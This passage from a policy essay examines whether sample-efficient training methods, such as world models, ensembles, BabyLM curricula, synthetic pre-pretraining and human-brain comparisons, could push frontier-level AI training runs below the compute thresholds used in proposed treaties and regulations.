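*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) tested such an agent on 26 Atari games. It could make 100,000 decisions in each game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. A few games raise the mean a lot, such as Breakout, where the agent scored almost 14 times the human level. It beat the human in 15 games, but it scored 0 in Freeway and 100 in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571.

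Before each decision, the agent searches through imagined futures, and it also reprocesses old experience with its latest world model. This takes a lot of computation per real interaction, but better search can reduce it. In a separate set of simulated robot tasks, the agent examined 32 imagined states per decision, while a rival method, TD-MPC2, predicted 9,216 for similar scores in some of them. In the team's own comparison on a hard walking task, eight simulated steps with the new search outperformed 50 with an older one. Progress here improved both sample efficiency and compute efficiency.

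*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its test games. That rate is low, since experienced players can get diamonds in about 20 minutes, but no earlier agent had obtained them from recordings alone. OpenAI's VPT agent had learned from 270,000 hours of video and mostly got no further than making sticks. k is about 100 when measured in hours of play.

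Part of that factor comes from better data and newer methods rather than the world model. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent with no world model that only imitated the players in the 2,541 hours, and it beat VPT too. Their recordings included the players' actual keystrokes, whereas VPT's video came with keystrokes predicted by another model. Practice inside the world model mattered most for the hardest items.

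Each frame that Dreamer 4 imagines takes four runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter network over at least 256 tokens, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Training on one recorded frame takes nearly as much. Starting from a basic version, the team cut the time per training step from 9.8 seconds to 1.7 and raised the speed of imagination on one H100 from 0.8 to 21 frames per second, while the quality of the predicted video improved. The r of a new method may therefore be high at first and fall as engineers work on it.

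An earlier Dreamer agent showed the same tradeoff between model size and data that scaling laws describe for text. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 paper on that agent, reports that larger models scored higher and needed less experience.

### Would these savings hold at frontier scale?

The language experiments measured k against different baselines, so the figures below are not a ranking. Most values of r/k are estimates from the reported model sizes and numbers of passes.

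| Method | Compared with | Data saving (k) | Compute at equal performance (r/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | Repeated text, usual weight decay | 2.1 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Ensemble of five models (Kim and colleagues) | Repeated text, usual weight decay | 3.75 | 6 to 12 |
| Ensemble of four, mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | One pass, large batch | 17.5 | 0.9 |
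| Masked-input regularisation (Xu and colleagues) | Strong weight decay alone | 1.3 | About 1.5 |
| Synthetic text (Yang and colleagues) | Repeated text | About 3.5 | 1.1 to just over 2 |
| Diffusion, 100 passes (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | Diffusion on new text | Nearly 100 | About 1 |

All of these experiments are small. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion distinct tokens when training from scratch, and Xu and colleagues up to 400 million, while the hypothetical frontier model described earlier used 20 trillion. The largest run, by Yang and colleagues, processed a trillion tokens, 50 billion of them distinct, and took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the EU threshold.

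Some evidence suggests that the savings will persist. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with two, four and eight times as much text, and the loss fell at nearly the same rate under every recipe, which implies a constant k. The best settings were also predictable. As long as the number of parameters grew in step with the text, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of passes near 16.

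But curves that make similar predictions for small datasets can make very different ones for large datasets. With unlimited text and parameters, Kim and colleagues' curves level off at a loss of about 1.9. Xu and colleagues' formula levels off at 0.31, which would mean predicting the next token with an average probability of about 73 per cent. When they fitted the formula to runs with up to 300 million tokens, it predicted losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula. Accuracy over such a short extrapolation does not make the formula reliable at trillions of tokens.

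Yang and colleagues tested their method at two scales, with mixed results. At the larger scale, the synthetic text recovered 48 per cent of the gain in question-answering, slightly more than at the smaller scale, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much distinct text. The share of synthetic documents with factual errors also fell, from 15 to 9 per cent. But the share of the gain recovered in predicting ordinary web text fell from about a half to a sixth.

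If Kim and colleagues' ensemble carried over unchanged, it would make a frontier run easier to detect because it would use more compute. If an ensemble that needs 3.75 times less text replaced a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run that already repeats its text, compute would rise to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the estimated r/k. That is above the California and New York thresholds if regulators count all the members together. The method would suit a government with plenty of chips but little text, such as one that wanted to train on a small collection of classified documents.

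These experiments may, however, understate how much compute sample-efficient methods could save, because most of the researchers were not trying to save compute. The same is true of NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by Q Labs that gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens and ranks the results by loss, with no limit on compute. Entrants have no reason to prefer a method that also needs less compute. A contest that capped both data and compute would better test whether sample efficiency can bring training runs below the thresholds.

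## Controlled experiments on curricula and built-in structure

Repetition, ensembles and imagined practice all save data by using more computation, but curricula and inductive biases might save data without extra computation. A curriculum presents the training data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. An inductive bias is an assumption that a designer builds into a learner before training, so that the learner favours some explanations and rules out others. For example, networks with the symmetries of physical space built in need no data to learn that a molecule behaves the same way when rotated.

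If curricula or built-in structure work well, they threaten compute thresholds more than repetition or ensembles do. Training on sorted text takes as much arithmetic per token as training on shuffled text, and a built-in assumption need not add any. Compute per example (r) can therefore stay near 1, so cutting the data by some factor cuts compute by about the same factor.

### The BabyLM Challenge

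Dozens of teams have tried both ideas in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that academic researchers have run every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on roughly as many words as a child hears, up to 100 million in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. These runs use very little compute. One of the organisers' models for the Strict track in 2025 had 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on a single H100. The EU threshold is more than eight million times higher.

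The central test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes on a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. GLUE and SuperGLUE measure comprehension after some fine-tuning, for example whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The first round also tested whether models given ambiguous examples learn a grammatical rule, such as "contains an adjective", or a superficial one, such as "contains the word *the*". Later rounds added tests of world knowledge, of tracking objects as they move, and of how closely a model's predictions match human reading times.

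*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which drew 162 models from 31 teams. ELC-BERT won both main tracks. Each of its layers reads a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas a layer in an ordinary network reads only the output of the layer before it. In the Strict track, ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall, against 0.71 for Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. This comparison overstates ELC-BERT's advantage, because its whole lead came from the test of whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones, which counted for a fifth of the total, and because Llama 2 took the comprehension tests without fine-tuning.

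The Strict-Small result is better evidence of a data saving. ELC-BERT scored 0.66 after training on 10 million words, while the best of the organisers' standard models scored 0.60 after training on 100 million. But ELC-BERT went through its text more than 2,000 times, or over 20 billion words in total, while the standard model went through its text 20 times, or about 2 billion words. If the two models were the same size, ELC-BERT used about ten times as much compute.

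Thirteen of the 31 teams tried a curriculum. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how badly a model predicted them, and some let the vocabulary grow during training. Most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically tested the main types of curriculum, found none that helped across the tests, and won a prize for the negative result. The main exception was an entry that kept passages from the same source together, shuffled the order of the sources, and joined each chunk of text to different neighbours 40 times. This did better than 40 passes over unchanged text, so the gain did not come from processing more words.

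The second round's winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in masked words and to predict the next word. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the best entries changed the training data, the training objective or the architecture, and entries that used more compute tended to score higher. The organisers did not want to reward teams for having the compute to make more passes over the training data, so from 2025 they limited the words a model could process, counting repeats, to 100 million in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks, which usually allows ten passes.

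With this limit in place, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) found no strong link between compute and score in either text-only track. The earlier link probably came mostly from repetition, although 22 models is a small sample. Curricula were again the most popular approach, but changes to the architecture or the training objective again did better. Even those changes gained little on the language tests. In the Strict track, the best entry, a diffusion model, scored 58.4, while GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit, scored 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 and the organisers' best model 57.3. The winner concentrated its masking on the words it predicted worst, which is somewhat like a curriculum because the masked words change as the model improves.

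The organisers of the 2026 BabyLM round kept the limit on exposure but decided against one on FLOP, because FLOP is harder to calculate than a word count and they feared the extra work would put some entrants off (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own two models led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September, with scores of 42.25 and 42.02. Both came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that chose, ran and analysed its experiments autonomously. One of its methods was to hide more of the nearby words that give an answer away, so that the model had to use information from further back.

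The best entry from outside the university scored 41.80 and had "curriculum" in its name. Curricula may have caught up with other methods, but half a point on an average of nine tests is a small difference, and some of the tests barely distinguish these models from random guessing. On everyday physical reasoning, for example, the compared models scored between 36 and 41, and random guessing would score 37.5.

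Extra training objectives have also done well in Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the best of 18 teams trained its model for 60 passes over the training data and had it predict the characters' pronunciation as well as the missing words.

The organisers' review of the first round, Wilcox et al. (2025), concludes that models can learn robust grammar from as much text as a child gets, though not yet in a way that a child plausibly could. Grammar is very different from the abilities that treaties would try to prevent, so good results at BabyLM are weak evidence of how much text or compute those abilities would require.

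### A head start from synthetic patterns

Pre-pretraining trains a model on synthetic patterns that follow strict rules before ordinary pre-training on text. The patterns have nothing to do with language, but predicting them takes skills that may also help with language, such as working out a rule from context or connecting distant parts of a sequence.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, took their patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. Their grids measured 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The rule was a small neural network with random parameters, which computed each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours. Each sequence of grids had its own rule, so a model could predict the next grid well only by inferring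 the rule from the earlier ones. They discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink to less than half their size, since these were too repetitive to teach much.

The team first trained a model on 164 million tokens of synthetic patterns. They then kept most of the network, replaced the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back, and trained it on web text, mathematics or computer code. In models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, this lowered the final perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 6 per cent reduction lowers the loss by about 0.06. The models also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the synthetic ones, to match the final result of a model trained on text alone. Using 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text for the first stage, about ten times as many, helped less.

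The data and compute needed for training fall together here. The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, and at a speed-up of 1.6 it would have matched the ordinary model after about 61 billion. The synthetic stage added around 0.3 per cent to that. With k at 1.6 and r close to 1, compute falls by a factor of about 1.6.

If the gain carried over to the frontier, it would cut a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.25 × 10^25, which is still above the EU threshold. Only runs within a factor of 1.6 of a threshold would drop below it. The effect on practical tests was also modest. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the share solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

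### The same idea at equal compute

Even this gain may come largely from comparison with a weak baseline. Training starts from random parameters, whose spread the designer chooses. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee's experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a similar benefit, a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02, changing nothing else. The ordinary model improved by 9.0 per cent, and the pre-pretrained model no longer outperformed it.

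Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of synthetic data under the new setting, so this experiment alone does not rule out a smaller benefit. Their main experiments were more thorough. They fixed total compute, spent 1 to 10 per cent of it on pre-pretraining, and compared the result with spending all of it on text. Besides cellular automata, they tried nested brackets, computer code, and an artificial language in which the model has to look up values that appeared earlier. The original researchers advised them, and one of the researchers' suggestions improved pre-pretraining results in some of the other tests.

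The comparison covered three situations:

| Situation | Training run | Share spent on pre-pretraining | Effect on predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is scarce | 100 million distinct tokens, 10^18 FLOP | 1, 5 or 10 per cent | Worse than more passes over the text |
| Text is plentiful | 10^18 to 9 × 10^18 FLOP, best model size for each method | 1 or 5 per cent | No significant gain |
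| Small model, much text | 881 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1 per cent | No gain |

The gain disappeared in all of them. A few scores on practical tests rose at the smallest budget, but one of those scores rose just as much when the first stage used ordinary web text.

Pre-pretraining did help when Stern and colleagues added it to a fixed amount of text without taking compute from anything else. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models that had first trained on brackets or cellular automata predicted new text better than the best ordinary model. The advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens. So the synthetic patterns seem to teach something useful, but a model can learn it from ordinary text unless the developer has very little.

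One reason may be forgetting. The models started to get worse at the synthetic patterns as soon as training switched from synthetic data to text. Stern and colleagues therefore used a larger budget, 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, to compare putting the synthetic data first with mixing it in evenly, at 5 per cent of every batch. Mixing prevented the forgetting, but it did not reliably improve the prediction of ordinary text. The same thing happened with code, so the problem is not limited to synthetic patterns. These runs were not carefully tuned, and a better mixing schedule might do more.

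Lee and colleagues found that synthetic data from simpler automata worked best as preparation for code, while data from more complex automata worked best for mathematics and web text. A developer therefore has to search for the right data, and the compute spent on that search should count toward the total.

Lee's largest run used about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as Stern's largest, and neither group repeated that run with the better starting values. A real gain at that scale is still possible, but I would not count on it, and I don't think regulators should either.

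### Does built-in structure lose its advantage with scale?

In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used the term "bitter lesson" for the argument that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that rely on human insight into the problem. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the usual examples, and recalls Frederick Jelinek's remark that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist.

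A head start from built-in structure should matter less as the amount of training data grows, because it saves a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a learner has to find the right explanation among a thousand equally likely ones, and each example rules out half of those that remain. The learner needs about ten examples. Building in the right answer saves only those ten, however much data the learner goes on to see. Similarly, if a head start saves 50 million tokens, a developer who would otherwise need 100 million saves half of them, one who would need 1 billion saves 5 per cent, and one who would need 20 trillion saves 0.00025 per cent.

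However, some assumptions help with every new example, so they save more data in larger runs. The symmetries of space, for instance, apply to each new molecule, which may be why the networks that had them built in increased their lead as compute grew.

Results conflict on whether the benefit of pre-pretraining lasts as training budgets grow. Stern found gains at 50 and 100 million tokens but none at 1 billion, which is consistent with a fixed head start. Lee's figures look more like a lasting advantage. On one collection of web text, the speed-up rose from 1.3 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model to 1.6 for the larger one, so the saving grew from about 7 billion tokens out of 32 billion to about 37 billion out of 98 billion. Stern's results deserve more weight because the models trained without pre-pretraining were better tuned in that study. Stern and colleagues also fitted curves to their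 results at three budgets and found no sign that any kind of pre-pretraining would overtake ordinary training at larger ones.

Rogers doubts that the bitter lesson applies neatly to language models, because they owe much of their success to the human knowledge in their training text. Sutton has similarly described them as a way of both using massive computation and putting in a lot of human knowledge. Unlike a Go program, which can generate as many games as it needs, a language model cannot generate the facts it needs to learn. Rogers therefore expects synthetic data to help models learn the form of language but not its content. On that view, built-in structure could reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn how language works, but not the amount it needs to learn about chemistry or computer security.

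Hand-built knowledge has worked very well in some narrow settings. In an online discussion of sample efficiency that included the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one participant cited a system that learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Its designers had built in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. Another participant objected that the system did not use deep learning and so revealed little about the gap between deep learning and people. The designers also knew which notions the games would require. In language, the most successful BabyLM entries have mostly relied on general changes to the architecture or training objective rather than on built-in knowledge of grammar.

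## Comparisons with children and the brain

No curriculum or built-in structure has yet brought a language model close to a child's rate of learning, so children remain the best evidence that much more sample-efficient learning is possible. The brain also gives a rough idea of how much computation such learning takes, which matters more for compute thresholds.

### How large the gap is

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to Warstadt and colleagues. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* cites an estimate of 3 to 11 million words a year, which would come to between 39 and 143 million by the same age. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood.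 *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million words by college age.

The difference between these estimates is tiny compared with the training sets of frontier models, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The hypothetical model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have processed 100,000 times as much text as Patel's young adult.

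This ratio differs from the data saving k because k compares learners at equal performance. As the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), even a mediocre language model from 2024 knew far more, across more subjects, than any one person. Models need part of the extra text to learn that wider range of knowledge.

Grammar allows a fairer comparison. Children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The same review found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently match people on any test of syntax. Most of the models' improvement comes from the first 10 million words, and the next 90 million help little with the constructions they handle poorly. Children clearly learn syntax from less data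 than models do, but these results do not suggest a factor of 100,000.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double between the first and second birthdays. The fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds rise about 1,500-fold over that year. κ stayed near 1 for small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard.

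Frank suggests that children's learning accelerates because their memory and processing speed mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out more. The parents' reports also reflect how talkative a child is, and a good fit to the data does not establish a cause. But if the acceleration is real, a learner that worked like a child would save more data the longer it trained, so small experiments would underestimate the saving.

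### What children see and hear

Counting words leaves out everything else that reaches a child's brain. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that the human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds before turning 12, so an eye would send about 250 terabytes in that time. The model's twenty trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the model.

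Patel replies that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Gwern adds that raw bits are a poor measure, because most of what we see is predictable from what we saw a moment earlier. Gwern also says that training on images as well as text has not much changed how models scale. These are good reasons to doubt that any one sense explains the gap, but they don't show that a child could do without all of them, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around.

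Researchers can test the idea more directly by giving a model what a child sees and hears. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, and it learned to match some words to objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the work with seven times as much data, from three children.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on a harder test. Two standard kinds of vision-language model, trained on 863 hours of head-camera video from young children, scored close to chance when they had to connect words and sentences with pictures. The same designs did far better when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs, and approached the performance of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from across the web. The captions described the photographs, but the speech in the children's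 videos seldom matched what was in view. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well words and pictures correspond, the photographs scored 0.92 and the videos 0.01. For today's methods, then, a child's sensory stream is more of an obstacle than an advantage, although children somehow learn from it.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had more success by leaving language out. They used 868 hours of such video, about three months of a child's waking life. Their network is given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and it fills in the rest. The full frame shows what things look like, so the visible patches of the later one mainly show what has moved. To find an object's outline, the researchers shift one small patch of the object and check which other parts of the picture the network moves with it.

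Without any labelled examples, the network tracked motion about as well as systems that had learned from labels, and it picked the nearer of two points more than 90 per cent of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Hiding 45 per cent of each frame instead made the results much worse. Both ways of hiding patches leave the same number visible and should need about the same arithmetic, so this looks like a gain in sample efficiency without using more compute. But the network does not learn the names of objects, and tracking motion is very different from the abilities that treaties would try to prevent.

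Head-camera recordings also miss much of a child's experience, so a model that fails on them has had less to learn from than any real child. The transcripts used in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) total 4.67 million words across all the children, while one child hears tens of millions. *Baby Scale* (2026), which used transcripts from the same collection of videos, found that models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

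### Evolution and the size of the genome

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done most of a child's training before birth. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and only 1 to 2 per cent of them code for proteins. The parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the brain acquires the equivalent of parameters during life.

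The genome's size limits how much knowledge a child can inherit, but a short rule can still greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Aw and colleagues' procedure for finding outlines is an example. They argue that such procedures are compact enough for a genome to specify, while the network learns everything else from experience.

If evolution mostly gave the brain a good learning rule, developers would have to find that rule only once, and every later training run would benefit. The search might take a lot of compute, but developers could spread it over thousands of small experiments, each far below any compute threshold.

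Patel also argues that a head start cannot explain why models learn slowly after pre-training. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay large numbers of experts to produce examples for each new skill. The contrast is less clear-cut than this suggests, because a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt, although it does not retain this after the session ends.

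### Brain size

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, so if a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a model 20 times larger might seem to be enough to match the brain's sample efficiency.

Under the usual scaling laws, increasing model size alone reduces the data needed by at most a factor of seven to ten, so Patel rules out size as the explanation for a gap of thousands or millions. This limit applies to models trained in the usual way. Gwern asks how sample-efficient a network several orders of magnitude larger would be if trained differently, and nobody yet knows.

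### Prior knowledge

Adults rarely learn anything from scratch. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years watching things move and bump into each other. Patel finds that self-driving systems needed three to four orders of magnitude more data even when those 16 years are counted.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues but left the rules and layout unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version.

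People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the key, spikes and other objects, they took 4.3 minutes. Adding decoy blocks, so that nothing stood out as an object, raised the average to 7.7 minutes. When the researchers hid all of these cues at once, it rose to 20 minutes, players died 40 times instead of 3.3, and their movements became almost random. The true average time is probably higher, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

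A comparison with a machine shows how much of the gap this might explain. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while a reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million in both cases. Changing the graphics therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, which is still very large. But the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, they struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agents of the time could not solve the larger game at all, so we can't learn from this experiment how people and machines would compare if people had no useful knowledge left.

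People acquire most of this knowledge in childhood, by processing experience. To give a model the same start, a developer would have to build the knowledge in or pay for the compute the model needs to learn it.

### Would closing the gap save compute?

Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve from today's models, but does not estimate how much compute a learner on that curve would need. Patel also doubts that AI companies need to close the gap in sample efficiency soon. They can train a model inefficiently once and sell its skills millions of times, and they hope to automate AI research first and leave that problem to the automated researchers.

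In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. He expects that training to take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Chinchilla, a language model from that year, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is below every threshold in the proposed treaties, including the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system. Byrnes thinks that knowing what runs in every giant data centre would be only marginally helpful.

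Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and still learns language, science and business. He admits that nobody knows how it works. He argues that such a powerful algorithm could still be undiscovered because valuable ideas occasionally go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. AI might shorten the search for a better learning algorithm, though Byrnes expects language models to be no more than useful tools in it.

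Others in the same debate expect that closing the gap will mostly take more compute. They attribute much of the gap to unfair comparisons, and expect world models, replayed experience, synthetic data and larger networks to close most of the rest, all of which require more computation per real example. On this view, training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming GPU can provide, and compute-based rules would remain useful. Byrnes objects that replay explains little about how people learn, because someone going over a memory attends to little else, so the brain has no spare time for thousands of extra passes.

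The controlled experiments favour the view that learning from less data takes more compute, at least with existing methods, since most of the large reductions in training text required as much compute as before or more. They provide little evidence about algorithms that nobody has found. Even if this view is right, it is not very reassuring for inspectors. A comment under *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized network if we understood the rest of how the brain works. They would draw about a megawatt, a tenth as much as the 10,000-chip facility described earlier.

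Gwern proposes using less data and compute by training extremely large networks for relatively few steps on a small, carefully filtered dataset. Each step would change the parameters by an unusually large amount, which Gwern hopes would push the network to generalise rather than memorise. Nobody has shown that this works. Gwern suggests testing it on models with several trillion parameters.

By the formula for training compute, a network with 100 trillion parameters that made one pass over 200 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the EU threshold. But its parameters would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Holding them would take 2,500 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training would need several times as much memory. A rule based on total FLOP would not cover such a run, while a rule based on the number of chips could, unless the developer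 kept most of the parameters in slower, cheaper memory. Gwern also expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training, so testing it halfway through would give little warning of its final capabilities.

### How much computation a human lifetime takes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most starts from the number of signals passing through the brain's synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the rated speed of one H100, is enough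 to match the brain's abilities. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching them requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Byrnes revised the estimate downwards in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He argues for fewer signals and about one FLOP for each, and concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough. He thinks the requirement could be lower still, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in early 2023 was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

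Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying by that gives a total for growing up that we can compare with the thresholds:

| Computation rate | Basis | Total over 20 years | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Below all of them, including Scher's monitoring line |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | Byrnes | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Above Scher's monitoring line, below every training cap |
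| 10^15 FLOP/s | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Slightly below Scher's cap of 10^24 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | High end of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the EU threshold, below California's and New York's |
| 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | Metaculus median | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Above California's and New York's, below the caps of Miotti and Aguirre |

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the brain's computation over 30 years at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which implies roughly 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. It also says that artificial networks trained with that much compute already have much, but not all, of human ability.

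We can use these totals to estimate r/k for a person. Dividing 6 × 10^23 FLOP by Patel's 200 million tokens gives about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per token, compared with 6 × 10^11 for the hypothetical frontier model with 100 billion parameters. The person uses about 5,000 times as much compute per token but needs 100,000 times fewer tokens, and so uses about 20 times less compute in total. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the person uses 2,000 times less compute than the model, and at 10^17 about five times more. This calculation counts all of the brain's computation as language learning, including what it uses for seeing and walking, and it assumes that the person and the model are equally capable, which they are not. Even so, it suggests that a learner with a human's sample efficiency might save far less compute than data.

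One H100 at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about 50 years to complete a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but 1,000 of them could finish it in 18 days if the work can run in parallel. A child learns from experiences in sequence, and a thousand copies of a child that each lived through a week might not learn as much as one person does in 20 years.

If Carlsmith's lifetime estimate is roughly right, the brain reaches human-level ability with less computation than several thresholds allow, so a machine could in principle do the same. His figures assume that the machine has enough fast memory and the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. The estimate is not a lower limit, because a better algorithm than the brain's might need less computation.

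We also can't tell from this argument when anyone will find such software, or how much compute the first working version will need. The lifetime total leaves out evolution's search for a good design, and a developer would similarly need compute for failed experiments on top of the final run. Early versions of a method also tend to be wasteful, as the first version of Dreamer 4 was. The first system to learn like a person could therefore need far more than 10^24 FLOP, enough for inspectors to detect. Its compute might fall below the thresholds only as engineers improved it.

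## Measurements from released models: compute needed for a fixed capability

Engineers have been reducing the compute needed to train language models to a given capability for years, and released models can be used to measure how fast. If one model reaches a certain test score with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it 18 months later with 10^24, the compute needed for that score has fallen tenfold, or 4.6-fold a year. Researchers call this catch-up progress. It is the relevant rate for a fixed threshold because it includes everything that reduces the compute needed to train a known ability, such as better learning methods, better data and help from stronger models.

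Published estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and some careful experiments find rates below 2. Over two years, the compute needed would fall ninefold at a rate of 3 and 3,600-fold at a rate of 60.

An estimate requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and few capability tests stay useful for long because newer models soon answer almost everything correctly.

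### The long-run estimate

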